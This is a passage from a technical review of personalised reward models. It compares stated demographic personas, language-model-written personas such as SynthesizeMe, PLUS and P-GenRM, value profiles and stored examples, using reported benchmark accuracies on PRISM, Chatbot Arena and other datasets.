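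The researchers also measured each surveyed attribute with a text feature, such as the count of numbers and capitalised words for factuality. On average, participants who rated an attribute as important did not favour its text feature noticeably more than others did, but they gave higher ratings to models that other participants considered strong on that attribute. Their stated priorities were therefore meaningful, but the text features were poor measures of what they meant. To use a statement such as "I value factuality", a reward model must recognise factuality as readers perceive it.

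Concrete requests were more informative about length. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in feedback on earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. This suggests asking new users directly how long they want answers to be. It is weaker evidence for personas written before any conversation, because these participants made their requests after reading responses.

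### Groups and individuals

Demographics describe groups, but members of a group often disagree. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) gives the example of a Reddit comment that four women rated for offensiveness. Two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one found it very offensive. The average falls between two points on the scale, so a model that predicted it perfectly would match none of the four ratings.

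Models can also mispredict how a demographic group rates texts. Researchers asked 23 open-weight models to rate texts from three of the datasets in *Beyond Demographics*, with and without a demographic profile, and compared their predictions with the ratings of people who matched the profile. None of the models were trained further on these ratings. The table shows three results for instruction-tuned models, the kind developers use as chatbots and judges. Ratings run from 0 to 1.

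| Profile | Rating task | Group's actual difference from the average | Change in the models' ratings with the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Offensiveness | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Woman | Offensiveness | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Asian | Politeness | −0.027 | +0.029 |

The models exaggerated one difference, predicted another that did not exist and reversed the third. For offensiveness ratings, a profile saying that the annotator was Black made predictions less similar to Black annotators' ratings than using no profile. The predictions worsened by the equivalent of moving 30% of the probability one point further from those ratings on the five-point scale. Profiles of Black women made predictions even worse, and larger models were no better at using profiles.

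Profiles did improve predictions for every group on average in models without instruction tuning. But Occhipinti and colleagues found that profiles mostly pushed all of a model's ratings in one direction, whichever group they named. This helped when the ratings had been too low or too high.

These results may overstate the harm to a reward model's rankings, because a shift that affects both responses in a preference pair equally would not change which one ranks higher. A stereotype about content would still affect the ranking. For example, a reward model that associates old age with a dislike of technical detail will rank a technical answer lower for an older engineer. Training on real choices should correct stereotypes that the data contradict, but in *Beyond Demographics*, adding attributes still barely improved the fine-tuned model's predictions for unseen annotators.

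### When an attribute bears on the question

Defenders of stated personas can reply that these tests mostly paired attributes with barely related questions. Someone's politics should help predict their answer to a survey question about gun control, but not whether they like bullet points. Orlikowski and colleagues cite earlier work in which attributes mattered most when they were relevant to the content, as when LGBTQ annotators judged homophobic texts.

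Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, call the lack of relevant information in a profile "persona sparsity", giving the example that knowing someone is a doctor reveals little about which drinks they like. They had GPT-4 and Command R+ predict people's choices in PRISM and their answers in OpinionQA, a collection of public opinion surveys, and then removed most of the profile. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's counts of correct answers.

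| Model and dataset | Full profile | Education, location and ethnicity | Religion only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, PRISM | 72.7% | 70.6% | 72.7% |
| GPT-4, OpinionQA | 63.4% | 61.2% | 58.8% |
| Command R+, PRISM | 71.9% | 67.8% | 67.1% |
| Command R+, OpinionQA | 61.6% | 61.2% | 54.6% |

For both models, reducing the profile to religion hurt predictions more on opinion surveys than on PRISM. GPT-4 predicted choices in PRISM as well with religion alone as with the full profile, probably because one response was often clearly better. These results support the reply, although the experiment did not isolate the effect of political views.

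Even on opinion surveys, more than a third of the answers predicted from a full profile were wrong. On 300 survey questions, the majority vote of three people who read the profile was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 62.3% for GPT-4. This suggests that the profiles lacked the necessary information, so a better judge might not have helped much.

A model's certainty ratings may indicate when a profile is relevant. When prompted to rate its certainty from 1 to 100, GPT-4 answered OpinionQA questions correctly 80% of the time when its certainty was high and 60% otherwise. With only religion in the profile, the number of high-certainty answers fell from 480 to 10 out of about 3,000. A personalised reward model could use the persona only when certainty is high, and a pooled score otherwise. In this test, it would have used the full persona for 16% of the questions.

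## Personas written by a language model from past choices

A language model can infer a persona from a user's past choices. Unlike a persona that the user states, it can include habits the user has never noticed, but a new user has to make a few choices before the model can write one.

A description in words has practical advantages over a vector or a prompt full of examples. It is short. *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2025) asks for summaries of at most 50 or 100 words. *POPI* notes that other models can use the description, including commercial ones whose weights developers can't change. A system can also update it without rereading the user's whole history. In *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (2026), the prompt contains the previous summary and the user's latest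 choices, with an instruction to revise the summary in light of those choices. Users can also read the description and correct it.

### One choice, several explanations

Suppose a user asks whether a city should ban cars from its centre. Response A is two friendly sentences in favour of a ban, and response B is four neutral paragraphs with arguments on both sides. The user chooses A, perhaps because it is shorter or friendlier, or because they agree with it. The persona "prefers short answers" would fit this choice but could still lead to a wrong prediction of the user's next one.

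More choices can separate these explanations. If the same user later prefers a long, friendly recipe to a short, dry one, length probably wasn't the reason. But that choice doesn't show what the user thinks of cars. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, call this problem preference attribution. It is hardest for users with few pairs, and the users they consider often have only 5 to 15.

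Language models can find a plausible reason for almost any choice, so a convincing persona may still be wrong. In *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) asked nine models to describe both a person who would prefer the chosen response and one who would prefer the rejected response. In one pair, someone asks whether brownies are suitable for a school cake drive. The chosen response is a simple yes, which suits a person who likes direct answers. The rejected one adds advice on packaging, which suits a practical person. GPT-4o matched personas written by Llama 3.1 405B to the responses they were meant to explain 91% of the time. The personas for rejected responses were only slightly less accurate than those for chosen ones. Balepur and colleagues used both kinds to train a response-writing model, rather than a reward model, to also serve people with less common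 tastes.

### Testing explanations on other choices

SynthesizeMe, a method by Ryan and colleagues, forms explanations from some of a user's choices and tests them on others. It splits each user's history by time. For a user with 20 preference pairs, it uses the first 10 to form explanations, the next 4 to test them and the last 6 to measure the final accuracy.

A language model first reads a prompt and its two responses from the early pairs, without seeing which one the user chose. It explains what the user might like and predicts the choice, and SynthesizeMe discards the explanation if the prediction is wrong. SynthesizeMe does this for ten random subsets of the early pairs, which gives ten sets of explanations. The language model then predicts the validation choices with each set in its prompt, and SynthesizeMe keeps the set that leads to the most correct predictions.

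Next, the language model turns these explanations and the choices behind them into a persona. Ryan and colleagues used a program to generate the final instruction for this step. The program proposed 20 instructions and 20 sets of sample personas, and searched for the combination whose resulting personas most improved predictions for a group of validation users. They ran this search only on PRISM, but the resulting instruction also worked on other data.

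SynthesizeMe then repeats the validation test with the persona in the prompt, this time to select the user's most informative preference examples. The judge receives both the persona and these examples.

The validation test is weak for users with short histories. In Ryan and colleagues' data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare responses from two anonymous models, the median user has seven pairs, which leaves one or two for validation. A random guess would get two choices right 25% of the time, so at least one of ten independent guesses would pass 94% of the time. The median PRISM participant has 22 pairs, with about four for validation. At least one of ten guesses would get all four right 48% of the time.

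*PREDICT* (2024) splits a description of a user's preferences, such as "short, friendly answers", into components, and a language model rates how strongly each of the user's examples confirms or contradicts each component. The method can then drop "short" and keep "friendly", whereas a test of the whole description might reject both.

### What SynthesizeMe's personas add

Ryan and colleagues built PersonalRewardBench from the real choices of 131 Chatbot Arena users and about 720 PRISM participants. They kept only prompts on which reasonable people might disagree, and removed pairs that five language models all judged correctly or all judged wrongly. Half of the users were used only for testing, so their choices did not influence the instruction for writing personas. The table shows how accurately Llama models, prompted as judges and not trained on preference pairs, predicted these users'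 later choices.

| Added to the judge's prompt | Chatbot Arena, 8B | Chatbot Arena, 70B | PRISM, 8B | PRISM, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 53.7% | 56.7% | 52.8% | 54.4% |
| List of facts from past conversations | 58.1% | 57.6% | 54.2% | 54.2% |
| Persona | 59.2% | 53.7% | 55.0% | 53.8% |
| Selected examples | 55.1% | 62.0% | 54.9% | 57.8% |
| Persona and selected examples | 61.6% | 62.0% | 55.2% | 57.0% |

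The persona helped the 8B model, which used an instruction optimised with the 70B model. For the 70B model, the persona alone was no better than no information about the user, and adding it to the examples did not help. A larger model may be able to draw its own conclusions from the examples, and a summary would then only lose detail. The 95% margins of error are about 4 points on Chatbot Arena and 1.2 points on PRISM, so the gain from examples is clearer than any difference between the versions that include them.

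Longer histories helped on Chatbot Arena, where each additional pair raised the 70B model's accuracy by about 0.8 points, but they didn't have the same effect on PRISM. Ryan and colleagues suggest this is because PRISM participants with more pairs had longer conversations about the same few topics.

A pooled reward model trained on both datasets was far more accurate than any of these judges, at 68.3% to 71.5% on Chatbot Arena and 63.5% to 64.3% on PRISM. Ryan and colleagues also trained reward models with SynthesizeMe's personas in the input. Adding the personas raised the 70B model's accuracy by 0.7 points on Chatbot Arena and 0.5 on PRISM, and lowered the 8B model's by about one point on both. These four changes are within the margin of error, so Ryan and colleagues recommend SynthesizeMe mainly for prompted judges.

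The prompts transfer well between models. Ryan and colleagues had one model write the persona and select the examples, and another predict the choices. Accuracy depended mostly on the model making the predictions, and GPT-4o-mini benefited even from prompts that Llama 3.2 3B had produced. A developer could therefore use a large model once to write each persona and a cheaper model as the judge, or do the reverse.

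When Qwen, GPT and Gemini models produced and used their own prompts, accuracy rose in 12 of 14 tests, by 0.4 to 3.2 points. Both exceptions were tests of Gemini 2.5 models on Chatbot Arena. Ryan and colleagues suspect these models had been trained on this public dataset.

### Training the summariser on the reward model's loss

Preference Learning Using Summarization (PLUS), the method of Nam and colleagues, trains the language model that writes the descriptions. This summariser reads a few of a user's preference pairs and writes a summary z. The reward model receives z in its prompt and scores the two responses in another pair from the same user. The summariser then earns

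log σ(r(x, chosen | z) − r(x, rejected | z))

This is the reward model's usual loss with the sign reversed. If one summary leads to a score gap of +2 and another to a gap of −1, their rewards are −0.13 and −1.31 respectively. Training makes the first summary's wording more likely and the second's less likely.

The reward model can only evaluate a finished summary, so Nam and colleagues can't train the summariser by showing it the correct next word, the way ordinary language-model training does. They instead use proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning algorithm that estimates how much each word contributed to the result and limits how far the summariser can change in one step. A separate penalty keeps the summariser's output close to the original model's. The summariser then stays fixed while the reward model trains on the new summaries with the Bradley-Terry loss, and the two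 updates alternate throughout training.

Every change to the reward model changes the reward a given summary receives, so the summariser's objective keeps changing during training. Nam and colleagues warn that the method may be sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. They suggest training the reward model on an untrained summariser's output first, or freezing the summariser after one pass through the data and continuing to train only the reward model.

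The table shows pairwise accuracy on simulated users, with a 0.5-billion-parameter reward model and a 3-billion-parameter summariser. In the last column, the training users preferred cats or dogs, while the test users chose between birds and rabbits.

| Information about the user | UltraFeedback-P-2 | UltraFeedback-P-4 | Pets, new animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pooled reward model) | 58.1% | 53.5% | 49.5% |
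| Vector from VPL's encoder | 58.4% | 54.2% | 44.8% |
| Examples in the prompt | 59.6% | 57.2% | 72.5% |
| Summary from an untrained summariser | 59.9% | 56.9% | 85.8% |
| Summary from PLUS | 69.4% | 62.1% | 93.7% |
| True preference in the prompt | 69.1% | 70.6% | 100% |

On UltraFeedback-P-2, PLUS did as well as a reward model given the user's true preference, so its remaining errors probably come from the difficulty of judging which response is more helpful or more honest. On UltraFeedback-P-4, PLUS closed about half of the gap between the pooled model and the model given the true preference.

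The test with new animals shows an advantage of describing users in words. A language model can interpret "prefers rabbits" even if no user in the preference data liked rabbits. VPL's vector was trained only to separate cat lovers from dog lovers, so its training did not determine how it should represent a rabbit lover. Even the untrained summariser did much better than VPL on this test. PLUS's further gain of 8 points over the untrained summariser is uncertain, because both results have a margin of error of 10 points.

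PLUS can work without the responses a user rejected. When the summariser's input included only the chosen responses, accuracy was 68.3% on UltraFeedback-P-2 and 62.5% on UltraFeedback-P-4. Nam and colleagues present this as closer to ordinary use, where people usually see a single response. But the chosen responses still reflected the simulated user's taste, because the user had picked them over an alternative. When a chatbot gives only one response, that response doesn't show what the user prefers, so the summary would have to be based on what the user writes.

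### Why GPT-4o's summaries did worse

Nam and colleagues also trained a 3B-parameter reward model on summaries by GPT-4o. Its accuracy on UltraFeedback-P-2 was 59.3%, no better than with an untrained 3B summariser (59.7%) and far below PLUS (69.9%), even though GPT-4o is a much stronger model than the 3B summariser.

GPT-4o probably did worse because it had to guess which differences between responses mattered. Two responses to the same prompt can differ in length, tone, detail and structure, and a sensible summary might mention any of these. The simulated users cared about either helpfulness or honesty. PLUS's summariser could learn this from the reward it received over thousands of training pairs, but GPT-4o had no such feedback. The small model's advantage probably came from having learned what these users cared about, rather than from being better at summarising.

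This knowledge is easier to acquire when there are only two types of user. On UltraFeedback-P-4, where users are more varied, PLUS's lead over GPT-4o's summaries shrank to 1.7 points, measured in a single run. Real users differ in many more ways, and on PRISM, PLUS's reward model was less accurate than the pooled one for unseen participants.

Training only the summariser didn't work either. When Nam and colleagues left the reward model untrained, accuracy was between 42% and 54%, so the reward model also has to be trained to use the summaries.

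The gain on UltraFeedback-P-2 is not well established, because PLUS barely beat the pooled model on that dataset in *Using Context Is Not Enough*. The pooled model's score also differs between the two studies, which suggests that their data was prepared differently.

Nam and colleagues also gave PLUS's summaries to other models. For 308 unseen PRISM participants, the summaries raised GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge from 65.9% to 72.1%, but GPT-4.1 scored 74.4% with or without them. The summaries may have helped GPT-4o mainly by describing what most people like. A test with summaries from the wrong users could have shown whether this was the case.

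### A new persona for each situation

SynthesizeMe and PLUS describe the user without regard to the current prompt. P-GenRM, a reward model by Zhang and colleagues, writes a new persona for every prompt. It reads the prompt, three of the user's past preference pairs and the candidate responses. It then writes the persona, derives weighted criteria from it and scores each response on those criteria.

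For example, the analysis of one participant's request for music recommendations gives 30 of 100 points to helpfulness, 20 to factuality and 10 to creativity. When the same participant asks whether people are responsible for immoral actions, 15 points go to philosophical engagement, which wasn't a criterion for the music request.

Zhang and colleagues train P-GenRM in three stages. It first learns to imitate evaluations written by OpenAI's o3, and the researchers keep only the successful ones. In the second stage, P-GenRM writes its own evaluations and earns

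0.5 × coverage + 1.0 × correct

Here "correct" is 1 if the response the user chose gets the higher score and 0 otherwise. "Coverage" is another language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how well the evaluation reflects the user's stated preferences. If the user hasn't stated any, a language model infers them. An evaluation with a coverage of 0.6 gets a reward of 1.3 if it ranks the responses correctly and 0.3 if it doesn't. The third stage uses increasingly difficult pairs and rewards only correct predictions.

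The following results are for models based on Llama 3.1 8B, on Ryan and colleagues' benchmark.

| Model | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge without information about the user | 56.4% | 52.0% |
| Prompted judge with SynthesizeMe | 61.1% | 54.7% |
| Pooled reward model | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| Reward model trained with SynthesizeMe | 69.8% | 62.8% |
| P-GenRM | 72.7% | 65.3% |

P-GenRM beat the pooled model by 5.5 points on Chatbot Arena and 2.0 on PRISM, with standard errors of about 2 and 0.6 points. The persona may not explain the whole gain, because P-GenRM also generates written reasoning before it assigns a score, and the pooled model doesn't. Testing a version of P-GenRM with the same training but no information about the user would separate the two effects.

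Zhang and colleagues varied the number of past pairs on Chatbot Arena. P-GenRM's accuracy was 59.8% with one pair, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. The model therefore depends heavily on the user's history, and with one or two pairs it did worse than the pooled model. Zhang and colleagues argue that three pairs are the minimum for recognising a consistent pattern. But the 8-point gain from the third pair is surprisingly large, and it's unclear why a fourth adds nothing.

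To test whether a persona for each situation is better than a fixed one, Zhang and colleagues gave o3 either SynthesizeMe's prompt or their own, without training it. Their prompt made o3 more accurate by 1.4 points on Chatbot Arena and 5.4 on PRISM. But their prompt can also include the user's stated wishes and ratings of individual attributes. PRISM collected this information in a survey, so part of the larger gain there may come from what participants reported about themselves. Chatbot Arena users filled in no such survey, and the gain there is smaller than its standard error.

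### Borrowing from similar users

P-GenRM can also evaluate the same responses several times and average the scores, which reduces the effect of any one wrong guess about the user. Some of these evaluations can use the histories of similar users. To find these users, Zhang and colleagues convert personas into vectors, group them into 50 clusters and refine the cluster centres with users' choices. A new user joins the nearest cluster, and P-GenRM selects the most similar users.

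The final score of a response is its average score based on the user's own history plus its average score based on similar users' histories. The two averages count equally, however many evaluations each contains. For example, if response A averages 7 on the user's own history and 5 on similar users' histories, while response B averages 6 and 6.5, the totals are 12 for A and 12.5 for B. B is therefore chosen, although A scores higher on the user's own history.

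| Evaluations per response | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 from the user's own history | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| 16 from the user's own history | 73.9% | 66.7% |
| 8 from own history, 8 from similar users | 74.9% | 67.4% |
| 32 from the user's own history | 75.6% | 67.7% |
| 16 from own history, 8 from similar users | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| 16 from own history, 16 from similar users | 72.6% | 64.6% |
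| 8 from similar users only | 66.9% | 57.7% |

Most of the improvement comes from repeated evaluation. With 16 evaluations in total, replacing half of the user's own with those of similar users added 1.0 point on Chatbot Arena and 0.7 on PRISM, gains about the size of the standard error. Using 16 similar users cancelled the gain, presumably because the additional users were less similar. Similar users alone were a poor substitute for the user's own choices.

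Zhang and colleagues tested reward models on unseen users with LaMP-QA, a collection of questions from an online forum with details of what each asker wanted to know. Six language models answered the questions. Three models, two of them among those six, scored the answers against these details to produce a reference ranking of the six. Each reward model then ranked the six using three past interactions per user. Zhang and colleagues measured agreement with the reference ranking using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. P-GenRM averaged 0.638 across three subject areas, compared with 0.581 for SynthesizeMe on an 8B model and 0.619 for Qwen3 235B as a judge.

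This is weak evidence. With six models and no ties, the correlation can change only in steps of 0.057, and swapping two neighbouring models in a ranking can be enough to move it one step. P-GenRM was one step ahead of Qwen3 235B in two subject areas and one step behind in the third. Ranking six models over a whole subject area is also a poor test of whether a reward model captures individual users' preferences.

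### Vague and invented personas

Untrained summarisers often write true but useless descriptions. On Pets, where the only question was whether a user liked cats or dogs, one summary described the user as liking affectionate and playful qualities, which fits both animals. Another described the user as wanting short, factual information, because the preferred sentences happened to be short. After training, PLUS's summariser named the preferred animal.

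Summaries of real people could still be vague after training. PLUS's summary of one PRISM participant begins, "Preferences lean towards a balanced response between detail and brevity." A reward model can't use this to choose between a long response and a short one.

SynthesizeMe's personas have a similar problem, since nearly half would pass as a description of a stranger. Ryan and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each persona was a strong match for what the same PRISM participant had written about their wishes. It rated 56.1% of the 70B model's personas as strong matches, compared with about 46% when personas were paired with random participants, so the personas contain some individual information. On Chatbot Arena, the most common themes were analytical depth, structured information and curiosity, which many people would claim for themselves.

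Some details have no basis in the user's choices. Two sample personas in the 8B model's optimised instruction invent an age for the user, and one introduces its subject as "Alex". The 70B model's instruction requires every persona to acknowledge the user's "struggles with pessimism and hopelessness" and their motivation to create positive change. Presumably this described someone in the training data, and the search kept it because the instruction as a whole improved predictions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's persona for another participant, who had asked about recipes, a football series and organised religion, also mentions creating positive change. The phrase may have come from the instruction rather than from the participant's choices.

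### Reading and correcting a profile

Users can read such a persona and correct it by hand, which nobody can do with a vector. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026), which studies text profiles in recommender systems, describes removing a wrong inference, such as a dislike of a subgenre, and adding a new interest, such as horror films. *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (2026) adds that users could change a profile temporarily when they are in the mood for something unusual.

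Readability also creates a privacy risk. A persona may mention someone's religion, politics or state of mind in plain language, so anyone with access can understand it, and other systems can use it as easily as the one it was written for. Vectors and stored examples contain private information too, but a vector is hard to interpret without the model that produced it. *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* recommends treating profiles as personal data and checking them for bias. Nam and colleagues advise developers to remove sensitive information before training a summariser, and Balepur and colleagues told their models to infer general traits, partly to avoid stereotypes.

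How much users gain from editing their personas is still unknown. Nam and colleagues suggest editing as future work, and Ryan and colleagues cite earlier work in which people trusted transparent recommender systems more, but neither team tested whether corrections improve a reward model's predictions. An edit matters only if the model relies on the persona, and Ryan and colleagues' 70B judge seems to have relied on the examples instead. If a user deletes "prefers short answers" from the persona, examples in the prompt may still indicate that preference.

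Users' corrections can also disappear when the system updates the profile. *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* prompts the model to combine the old summary with recent behaviour and remove conflicting parts. If a user edits the profile to say they want detailed answers but keeps choosing short ones, the model may delete the correction. To prevent this, a system would have to store users' edits separately from its own inferences and choose between them when they conflict.

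## Direct comparisons of identifiers, examples and descriptions

The studies described so far used different data, base models and users, so comparing their accuracies can't show which user representation works best. Three studies each tested several representations or methods on the same task, but their rankings conflict. Past examples in the prompt worked best in one study and no better than guessing in another.

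### Usable information

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, measured how much a representation helps a language model predict one person's ratings. They fine-tuned one copy of Gemma 2 9B to predict ratings from the text alone, and another copy to predict them from the text and a user representation z. The usable information in z is the difference between the two copies' average losses on held-out ratings:

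I(z) = average of [−ln p(rating | text)] − average of [−ln p(rating | text, z)]

Here p is the probability a copy gives to the rating the person chose. The unit is the nat, because the formula uses the natural logarithm. For preference pairs, −ln p is the Bradley-Terry loss, so I(z) is how much lower a personalised reward model's loss is than a pooled one's.

Suppose a user makes three choices between two responses. Without information about the user, the model gives the chosen responses probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, for an average loss of 0.65. With a profile, the probabilities are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.45, and the average loss is 0.46. The profile therefore contains 0.19 nats of usable information, although accuracy stays at two out of three. Usable information increases when the model becomes more confident in correct predictions or less confident in wrong ones.

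The result depends on the model as well as the representation. Information that the model can't extract has zero value, and a representation that misleads the model has negative value.

### Predicting the ratings of unseen people

Sorensen and colleagues used this measure on six datasets. They trained on half of the raters, tested on the other half, and repeated this with five random splits. They also split each rater's answers at random into examples and answers to predict. Another language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, turned the examples into a value profile, an inferred persona that lists the rater's values and beliefs. The comparison didn't include identifiers, which can't help with unseen raters.

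The table shows accuracy, with usable information in nats in brackets. The number of examples was at most 32 in OpinionQA, the hate-speech data and ValuePrism, 16 in DICES and 8 in the last two rows.

| Dataset and task | Raters | No information | Demographics | Value profile | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA, US opinion survey | 10,000 | 52.0% | 61.0% (0.128) | 60.3% (0.117) | 62.3% (0.158) |
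| Hate speech in comments | 864 | 70.5% | 70.7% (0.003) | 74.8% (0.060) | 76.3% (0.079) |
| DICES, toxicity of conversations | 160 | 71.8% | 71.6% (0.002) | 75.7% (0.074) | 77.0% (0.105) |
| ValuePrism, moral judgements | 4,500 | 59.2% | None available | 77.3% (0.286) | 77.9% (0.305) |
| UK opinions | 259 | 24.8% | 25.3% (0.016) | 25.8% (0.022) | 27.9% (0.042) |
| PRISM, choice of chatbot response | 1,400 | 56.6% | 58.6% (0.005) | 60.4% (0.020) | 58.0% (0.009) |

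Examples contained the most usable information on every dataset except PRISM. On the four largest datasets, value profiles kept between 71% and 94% of the information in the examples. The 94% figure is for ValuePrism, where values, rights and duties take the place of human raters and are easy to put into words.

Summarising still loses information. On OpinionQA, Gemini wrote each profile from more than 30 of the person's answers on average, but the profile was only as informative as eight raw examples. The quality of a profile also depends on the model that writes it. On DICES, Gemini's profiles were helpful, but those written by the 9B and 27B versions of Gemma 2 had negative usable information.

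Demographics beat value profiles only on OpinionQA. Political ideology alone contributed 0.091 nats there, compared with 0.002 for sex. Combining demographics with the value profile gave 0.158 nats, as much as the examples did. On the hate-speech and toxicity ratings, demographics added almost nothing for unseen raters, as in *Beyond Demographics*.

Ratings of single texts may overstate how much a reward model would gain from profiles. Sorensen and colleagues also tried replacing individual profiles with a few shared ones. They selected a small set from 100 written profiles that together best predicted the training raters' answers, then assigned each new rater the profile that best predicted the answers they already had from that rater. On DICES, two shared profiles kept 60% of the information in the raters' examples, individual profiles kept 71%, and eight shared profiles kept 93%. The profiles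 in the set of two mainly separate people who tolerate offensive language from people who are sensitive to it. This difference helps predict whether someone will call a conversation toxic, but it cancels out in a preference pair if it affects both responses equally.

PRISM is the most relevant dataset for reward models because it alone has choices between chatbot responses. The researchers used the first turn of each conversation and paired the chosen response with the next highest rated, which left about 8,000 pairs, fewer than six per person. Profiles appeared to do better than examples, but the difference is within the margin of error. One survey field gave 0.013 nats, more than the examples did. Judging by its name, "order_stated_prefs", it may only record the order in which the survey listed some attributes. If so, the field contains no information about anyone's taste, and differences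 of this size on PRISM are noise.

A readable profile has other uses that may justify some loss of information. In one test, Gemini received two profiles and two sets of predicted ratings and had to match them. It was right 80% of the time on PRISM and 90% to 96% of the time on the other datasets, compared with 50% by chance. The profiles therefore mostly changed predictions in ways that followed from their wording, so a user could anticipate the effect of editing one.

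### Users with plenty of training data

Dong and colleagues studied the opposite situation, with few users and many choices from each. Their version of P-SOUPS has six users, their version of TL;DR has five, and their version of PersonalLLM has eight. The main test used new pairs from the same users. The table shows average pairwise accuracy with the largest training sets, which had 50,000 samples for P-SOUPS, 35,000 for TL;DR and 100,000 for PersonalLLM. All the models use Llama 2 7B.

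| Method | Information about the user | PersonalLLM | TL;DR | P-SOUPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | None | 74% | 64% | 49% |
| Identifier in the prompt | Identifier | 72% | 61% | 50% |
| Separate reward models | Identifier | 86% | 62% | 80% |
| P-RLHF | Identifier | 88% | 68% | 86% |
| VPL | Examples, as a vector | 74% | 64% | 62% |
| GPO | Examples, as vectors | 81% | 59% | 51% |
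| Three retrieved examples in the prompt | Examples, as text | 51% | 49% | 48% |

The format of an identifier can greatly affect accuracy. The methods in the second and fourth rows receive the same identifier, one as text and the other as a learned vector. Their accuracies differ by 36 points on P-SOUPS, where the users disagree about nearly everything.

On TL;DR, where the workers mostly agree, P-RLHF beat the pooled model by only 4 points and the best non-personalised model by 3. The best non-personalised model was an existing reward model that Dong and colleagues hadn't trained on TL;DR, and it reached 65%.

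The ranking of the methods also depends on the amount of training data. With 1,000 samples from P-SOUPS, separate reward models were right 74% of the time and P-RLHF 55%. With 10,000 samples, P-RLHF was more accurate, at 83% compared with 79%. P-RLHF has to learn what its vectors mean while it learns the preferences, and the six users' opposing choices probably make this hard when data are scarce. Separate models avoid this conflict because each is trained on only one user's choices. On PersonalLLM, where users agree more often, the two methods were equally accurate at 1,000 samples.

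Accuracy varies widely between users, which averages don't show. One of the eight simulated users in PersonalLLM disagrees with the majority on two thirds of the pairs. GPO predicted this user's choices with 81% accuracy, compared with 71% for a separate model, 57% for P-RLHF and 35% for the pooled model. But for two other users, GPO did slightly worse than chance. VPL's accuracy was identical to the pooled model's for all eight users, which suggests that its reward model did not use the user embedding, a failure that Kim and Kim later studied.

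### Thirty pairs from a new user

Dong and colleagues also tested how well methods adapt to a new PersonalLLM user who has provided 30, 100 or 300 preference pairs.

| Method | 30 pairs | 100 pairs | 300 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Reward model of the most similar known user | 73% | 74% | 75% |
| Pooled model, fine-tuned on the new user's pairs | 71% | 73% | 72% |
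| GPO | 83% | 85% | 85% |

A separate model trained on the full dataset reached 85%, and GPO came close with only 30 pairs. Fine-tuning the pooled model on the new user's pairs for one epoch made it slightly worse, even with 300 pairs. GPO can do better because meta-learning prepares it for small sets of examples.

P-RLHF, which had the highest accuracy for seen users, was not tested on new users because it needs further training to represent them. The table therefore can't show that GPO is better than a P-RLHF model with newly fitted vectors.

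GPO's good result also conflicts with *Using Context Is Not Enough*, where GPO received four examples instead of at least 30 and performed at chance on PersonalLLM. The pooled model also performed at chance in that study, compared with 74% here, so the two studies must have used very different pairs or users from the same dataset.

### The loss on safety and reasoning tests

Fitting a reward model to a user's taste may make it worse at judging things people should agree on, such as whether a calculation is correct. Dong and colleagues call this the personalisation tax and put it at up to 20%. They tested three ways of fine-tuning a reward model that initially scored 92% on safety and 84% on reasoning in RewardBench. Each cell below gives safety accuracy, then reasoning accuracy.

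| Fine-tuning method | PersonalLLM | TL;DR | P-SOUPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled choices | 83%, 75% | 87%, 83% | 70%, 58% |
| Identifier in the prompt | 83%, 75% | 93%, 83% | 70%, 54% |
| Separate models | 88%, 83% | 93%, 84% | 82%, 77% |

The name "personalisation tax" doesn't fit these results well, because the pooled model lost more accuracy than the separate models on all three datasets. On P-SOUPS, pooling reduced safety accuracy by 22 points, and separate training reduced it by 10. Contradictory training data is a likelier cause of the loss. Each separate model trains on consistent choices, but when six users with opposite tastes judge the same responses, their pooled choices are close to random labels, and a model trained on random labels can lose abilities it had before.

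The separate models still lost accuracy on P-SOUPS, so developers who fine-tune on individual preferences need to repeat general safety tests afterwards. The experiment doesn't show how P-RLHF, VPL or GPO would affect these scores.

### Answers written to suit a particular user

*Personalized RewardBench* tests reward models on 2,830 forum questions from LaMP-QA, each asked by a different person. For each question, LaMP-QA lists about five aspects that the asker wanted an answer to cover. The researchers told Gemini 3 Flash to write two short answers to each question, the first covering these aspects and the second avoiding them. A reward model is correct if it scores the first answer higher.

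No asker chose between the answers, so the benchmark measures whether a reward model can recognise an answer that meets a list of needs. Five annotators, who could see this list, rated the answers from 1 to 5. They gave the chosen answers at least 4.8 for covering the listed needs and the rejected ones less than 1.5. The rejected answers also averaged lower on helpfulness (4.3 to 4.6, compared with 4.9 to 5.0) and scored somewhat lower on accuracy and relevance, although the researchers conclude that the two answers differ only in how well they suit the asker.

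The benchmark's example shows why a reward model can succeed without knowing the user. A doctoral student who is bored with their research asks whether to tell their supervisor. The chosen answer recommends an open conversation with the supervisor. The rejected answer discusses how to make the research more interesting and never mentions the supervisor, so any reader of the question could see which answer addresses it.

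Gemini 3 Flash identified the chosen answer 72% to 76% of the time without information about the user, depending on the subject area, and 98% to 99% of the time with the list of aspects. The gap of over 20 points suggests that knowing the user's needs is valuable, although the near-perfect score is unsurprising because the model had written the answers it judged from the same list. The answers also differ in style. Simple classifiers using only the frequency of words such as "the" and "of", or statistics such as sentence length, were right 61% to 65% of the time.

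### Testing PAL without known users

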